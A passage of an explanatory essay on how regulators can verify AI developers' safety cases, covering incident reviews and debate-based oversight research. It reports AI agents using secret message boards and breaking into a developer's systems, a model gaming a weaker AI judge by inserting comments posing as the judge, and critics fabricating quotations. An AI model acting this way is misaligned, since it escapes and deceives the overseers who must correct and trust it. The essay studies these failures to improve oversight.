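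OpenAI set the dates METR could investigate, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data METR reviewed came from the last week of that period. Agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and continued breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but METR had agreed not to investigate either of these. METR also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that an investigation into such questions could take weeks or months.

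OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the investigation. METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. But METR admits that it worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its decisions during drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions.

### Whether developers would look harder

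A developer may avoid looking for incidents if finding one would hurt it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one of its agents has broken into somebody's computers without anyone noticing. A review that would certainly find any such breach costs $1 million. Reporting a breach costs $10 million in fines and lost business, but if the victim finds it first, the cost is $30 million. Victims find 20% of such breaches.

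A developer that does not look expects to lose 0.5 × 0.2 × $30 million, or $3 million. One that looks and reports what it finds expects to lose $1 million for the review plus 0.5 × $10 million, or $6 million. Not looking therefore saves the developer an expected $3 million.

A regulator could change this by punishing reported breaches less severely. If reporting a breach cost $2 million instead of $10 million, the total expected cost of looking would fall to $2 million, and the developer would do better to look. Even at the original penalties, looking would become the cheaper choice if victims and other outsiders found more than 40% of breaches.

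Whether the burden of proof changes a developer's incentives depends on what the developer has to prove. A duty to report known incidents gives it no reason to look for more, and a long list may help anyone who sues. But if the developer must show, before releasing a model, that it has searched its logs thoroughly, failing to search could delay the release. For a leading developer, the delay would probably cost far more than the review.

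The developer could still search in a way that was unlikely to find anything. To test for this, a verifier could plant invented breaches in a copy of the logs, much as it could plant errors in old safety cases, and see how many the developer found. But the verifier could only plant the kinds of breach it thought of, and before July 2026 few people would have thought of a secret message board run by AI agents.

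## Whether a weaker verifier can judge a stronger party's argument

A verifier can repeat a calculation or look up a record, but it has to judge an argument on its merits. A developer can now have its best AI model write that argument, and the model may know more about the subject than anyone on the verifier's staff. Most proposals for helping a weaker judge give it a second expert to attack the first one's claims.

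### How a debate narrows an argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two equally capable AI systems answer a question and take turns criticising each other before a human judge. Training rewards each system only for winning. The judge only has to settle the last point on which the two disagree, not work out the answer. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

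One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose the first debater, Alice, claims there are 173 primes below 1,024. The true number is 172, and the second debater, Bob, knows this. The judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to test a thousand.

1. Alice has to split her total between the two halves of the range. She claims 97 primes below 512 and 76 from 512 to 1,023.
2. Bob disputes the 76, because the true figure is 75.
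3. Alice splits the 76 into 38 primes from 512 to 767 and 38 from 768 to 1,023. Bob disputes the second figure, which should be 37.
4. They continue until, after ten splits, only one number is left. Alice now has to claim that 1,001, for example, is prime.
5. The judge divides 1,001 by 7, gets exactly 143, and declares Bob the winner.

If Alice had told the truth, every half Bob could dispute would also have been true, and he would have lost. Doubling the range adds only one round, so 100 rounds would settle a claim about all the numbers below 2^100. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2026) shows more generally that, for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

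An argument about safety can narrow in a similar way. Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring would catch an AI agent tampering with code. A critic disputes one step in the argument, that the monitor sees every command. The developer cites its logs, and the critic points to an entry showing a command that ran while monitoring was off. The judge has to read only that entry, but it settles the dispute only if the log is authentic. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin toss if the coin stays hidden.

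### When neither side can find the false step

Bob won because he knew the true count for every range. A critic may know that a conclusion is wrong without knowing where the argument for it fails. Suppose a false conclusion rests on 1,000 smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither side can find the false one. A critic that picks a claim at random will pick a true one 99.9% of the time and lose. Researchers call this kind of argument an obfuscated argument.

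Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras first worked on a related problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In the original debate game, an honest debater might need an impossibly large amount of computation to find the right reply. Their paper describes debates that an honest debater can win with a reasonable amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more, if the honest debater can go through the whole line of reasoning step by step in a reasonable time.

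*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a later protocol that no longer requires the critic to find the false claim. Instead, the critic estimates how likely each smaller claim is to be true, and the first debater has to show that one of the estimates is wrong. In the example, the critic could give every claim 99.9%. That estimate is far too high for the false claim, but the first debater doesn't know which claim is false either. If the claims are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are true is about 37%, so the judge should not accept the conclusion. An honest argument can also fail if small changes in the estimates would overturn its conclusion.

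### Training a model to write checkable answers

A developer could also train its model to write arguments that a weaker reader can check. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed training a prover to persuade a weaker verifier while the verifier learns when to believe it.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using school mathematics problems. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that a small verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. They also kept retraining the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. As training went on, people with limited time also checked the helpful prover's solutions more accurately. Training a model only to get the right answer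 made its solutions harder for people to check, but that model solved more problems than the helpful prover.

This training needs problems with known answers so that the trainer can tell which solutions are wrong, but nobody has a large collection of safety arguments labelled true or false.

### Experiments with weaker judges

The first clear successes came from reading-comprehension tests in which the debaters could read a long story and quote from it, but the judge could not read it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that may be false. In earlier experiments, debates of only one or two turns had not significantly helped judges.

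In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with AI models. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, up from 60% without help, and weaker AI judges reached 76%, up from 48%. However, these judges couldn't see the story, so they could learn a lot from the quotations alone. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues added tasks such as mathematics and programming, in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate still did better than consultancy with an assigned answer, but did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone.

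A more recent paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), explains some of these mixed results. It tested five pairs of AI models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The stronger model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker model, with nothing hidden from it, judged whether the solution was correct. In three pairs, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over hearing the proposer alone, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

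The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections, though this explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs. In one of the pairs without a gain, the judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts after hearing only the proposer, but in 31% after a debate, when it had started to summarise the two sides instead. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement rather than from later rebuttals.

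A developer might also train a model on reviewers' verdicts, which could teach it to fool them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports this happening on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments posing as the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and the judge approved more solutions as accuracy fell. Training a critic against the model kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%.

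The critic also learned to mislead. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution it was attacking, and the judge often believed them. Letting the other side respond fixed much of the problem.

None of these methods removes the disadvantage of being weaker. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) rated models' general ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead wins about 91% of the time. With a 400-point gap, the weaker model won about 52% of debates in which it defended the truth before a judge. In three other oversight games, such as finding a flaw that a stronger model had planted in code, it succeeded 9% to 14% of the time. Success rates fell further as the gap widened.

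The weakest judges may do better if the experts cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports an experiment in which two AI experts worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved results by 6.3% for the weakest judge but made results about 3% to 4% worse for two stronger judges. A judge who relies on the experts' agreement has no protection if they agree on something false.

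### What sways human judges

A regulator's judges will be people, at least for important decisions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, using arguments written by Claude Opus 4.5. About half the participants held a false belief about their topic beforehand. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while accuracy after hearing a single expert was about 50%, no better than guessing.

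An accuracy of 58% is too low to decide whether to release a dangerous model. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised it to 65%. Another option is to act only on confident verdicts. In the combined sample of people who had read debates, those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the sample. Letting the judges discuss the case before deciding didn't help. Results for AI judges varied widely. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72% to 48%.

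Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments using a rhetorical trick, such as adding jargon or padding. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical rewrite might sway people less.

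The order of speakers mattered even more. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. A developer that submits its safety case before critics respond is speaking first, so a regulator could have some of its reviewers read the criticism first. Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. This may be because careful readers tend to cite physical evidence, but asking judges to name the evidence behind each verdict would take little effort.

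The AI debaters in these experiments argued against each other. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) instead compared AI systems with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the political issues, prepared for about eight hours each and earned bonuses for changing minds. In text conversations with members of the public, they moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, 4.6 points less than the AI systems did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap.

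The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Its usual replies averaged 294 words, compared with the debaters' 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how much people changed their minds than the number of accurate claims. People were also largely unable to tell when their partner was making things up.

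Reviewers of a safety case have several advantages over these participants. They know the subject better, have weeks to look things up, and can hear from an opponent. But a safety case may contain hundreds of claims, and checking 37 takes about six hours at ten minutes each.

### Research papers that experts rejected

Experts can be much harder to impress than the public. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

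Some of the faults took little expertise to find. Anyone could see that both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit. One agent tried six measures of its own design and concluded that no measure of that kind would work, an error that a reader trained in research methods could have spotted without knowing the topic. But the reviewer had to know the earlier work to see that this agent's paper added little to it.

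The agents also asked for criticism from AI reviewers, who raised many of the same faults as the human experts. However, the reviewers listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. One AI review tool recommended accepting early drafts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether it would have recognised a good one.

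The experts had spent months on the same questions before they read the agents' papers. A regulator will rarely find independent reviewers who are that well prepared. Ordinary reviewers are much less consistent. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

The agents also made the experts' task easier by being honest. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, and the agents reported that their experiments had failed. A developer that wanted approval could leave out the failures. The study covered only two papers, whose reviewers knew that AI had written them, and newer models may make fewer obvious mistakes.

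### Paying someone to argue the other side

A regulator could charge developers a fee to pay for a reviewer who argues against each safety case. The reviewer would need access to the developer's records, because the debaters who helped judges most could quote from a text the judge had not seen. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that one good written criticism may be more useful than a long exchange.

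The reviewer's pay would affect which objections it raised. Suppose the regulator pays $50,000 for each objection it upholds and deducts $50,000 for each one it rejects. If the regulator always rules correctly, the reviewer can expect to profit only from objections that are more likely right than wrong. With a deduction of $12,500, it could expect to profit from any objection with more than a 20% chance of being right, which may be better when missing a danger is much worse than investigating a false alarm. But if the regulator upheld more than half of all false objections, the reviewer could expect to profit from raising objections it knew were false, even with equal payments and deductions.

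A critic whose job is to object will object to good safety cases too. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the critic was told to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on defeating them. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. The judge should therefore give no weight to the fact that an objection was raised, only to what it finds when it checks the objection.

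Rival developers could also act as critics, and a judge who checks each objection doesn't need to trust their motives. But debate relies on one side's loss being the other's gain. If two developers depend on the same kind of test, neither has much reason to tell the regulator that it is unreliable, because both would suffer. A reviewer who doesn't sell AI models would be more likely to raise the problem.

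### Shorter submissions and borrowed AI

Limiting the length of submissions would reduce the advantage that AI gets from volume, and it can also restrain critics. Before Kenton and colleagues introduced word limits, their critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. A regulator could instead limit the main argument to perhaps 30 pages, let the developer put its evidence in appendices, and have the opposing reviewer choose which appendices the judge should read closely.

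Verifiers could also use AI to read long submissions. This requires little trust when the AI points out a contradiction between two pages, because a person can read both. If the AI finds nothing wrong, the person has to trust that it looked properly. Verifiers could test how thorough it is by planting errors in submissions, as they could with human reviewers.

A model supplied by the developer under review might miss the same faults as the model that wrote the argument, or the developer might have trained it to be lenient. The verifier could instead run a model with publicly available weights on its own computers, though that model would probably be weaker than the developer's best. But the results of Elasky and colleagues' experiments depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at finding faults, so a weaker model may still be useful if it finds faults its human users would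 miss.

### Where the judge needs the developer's knowledge

A judge with general training can settle many disputes, such as whether a quotation is accurate or a claim is consistent with a log, once somebody points to the relevant part of the record. Some questions also require specialist knowledge. For example, to decide whether a test of hacking skill resembles a real attack, the judge has to know how attackers work and what the model can do with better tools. Honest experts may disagree on such questions even when they agree on every fact in the record.

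Ranking faults by severity also takes detailed knowledge. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study found many of the right problems but did not show which were fatal. A regulator with a list of 60 objections has to decide which ones should stop a release, and an opposing reviewer has an incentive to call them all serious.

A debate also covers only what the debaters think to raise. If neither side thinks of a danger like the message board that OpenAI's agents used, the judge could rule correctly on every point raised and still approve an unsafe system.
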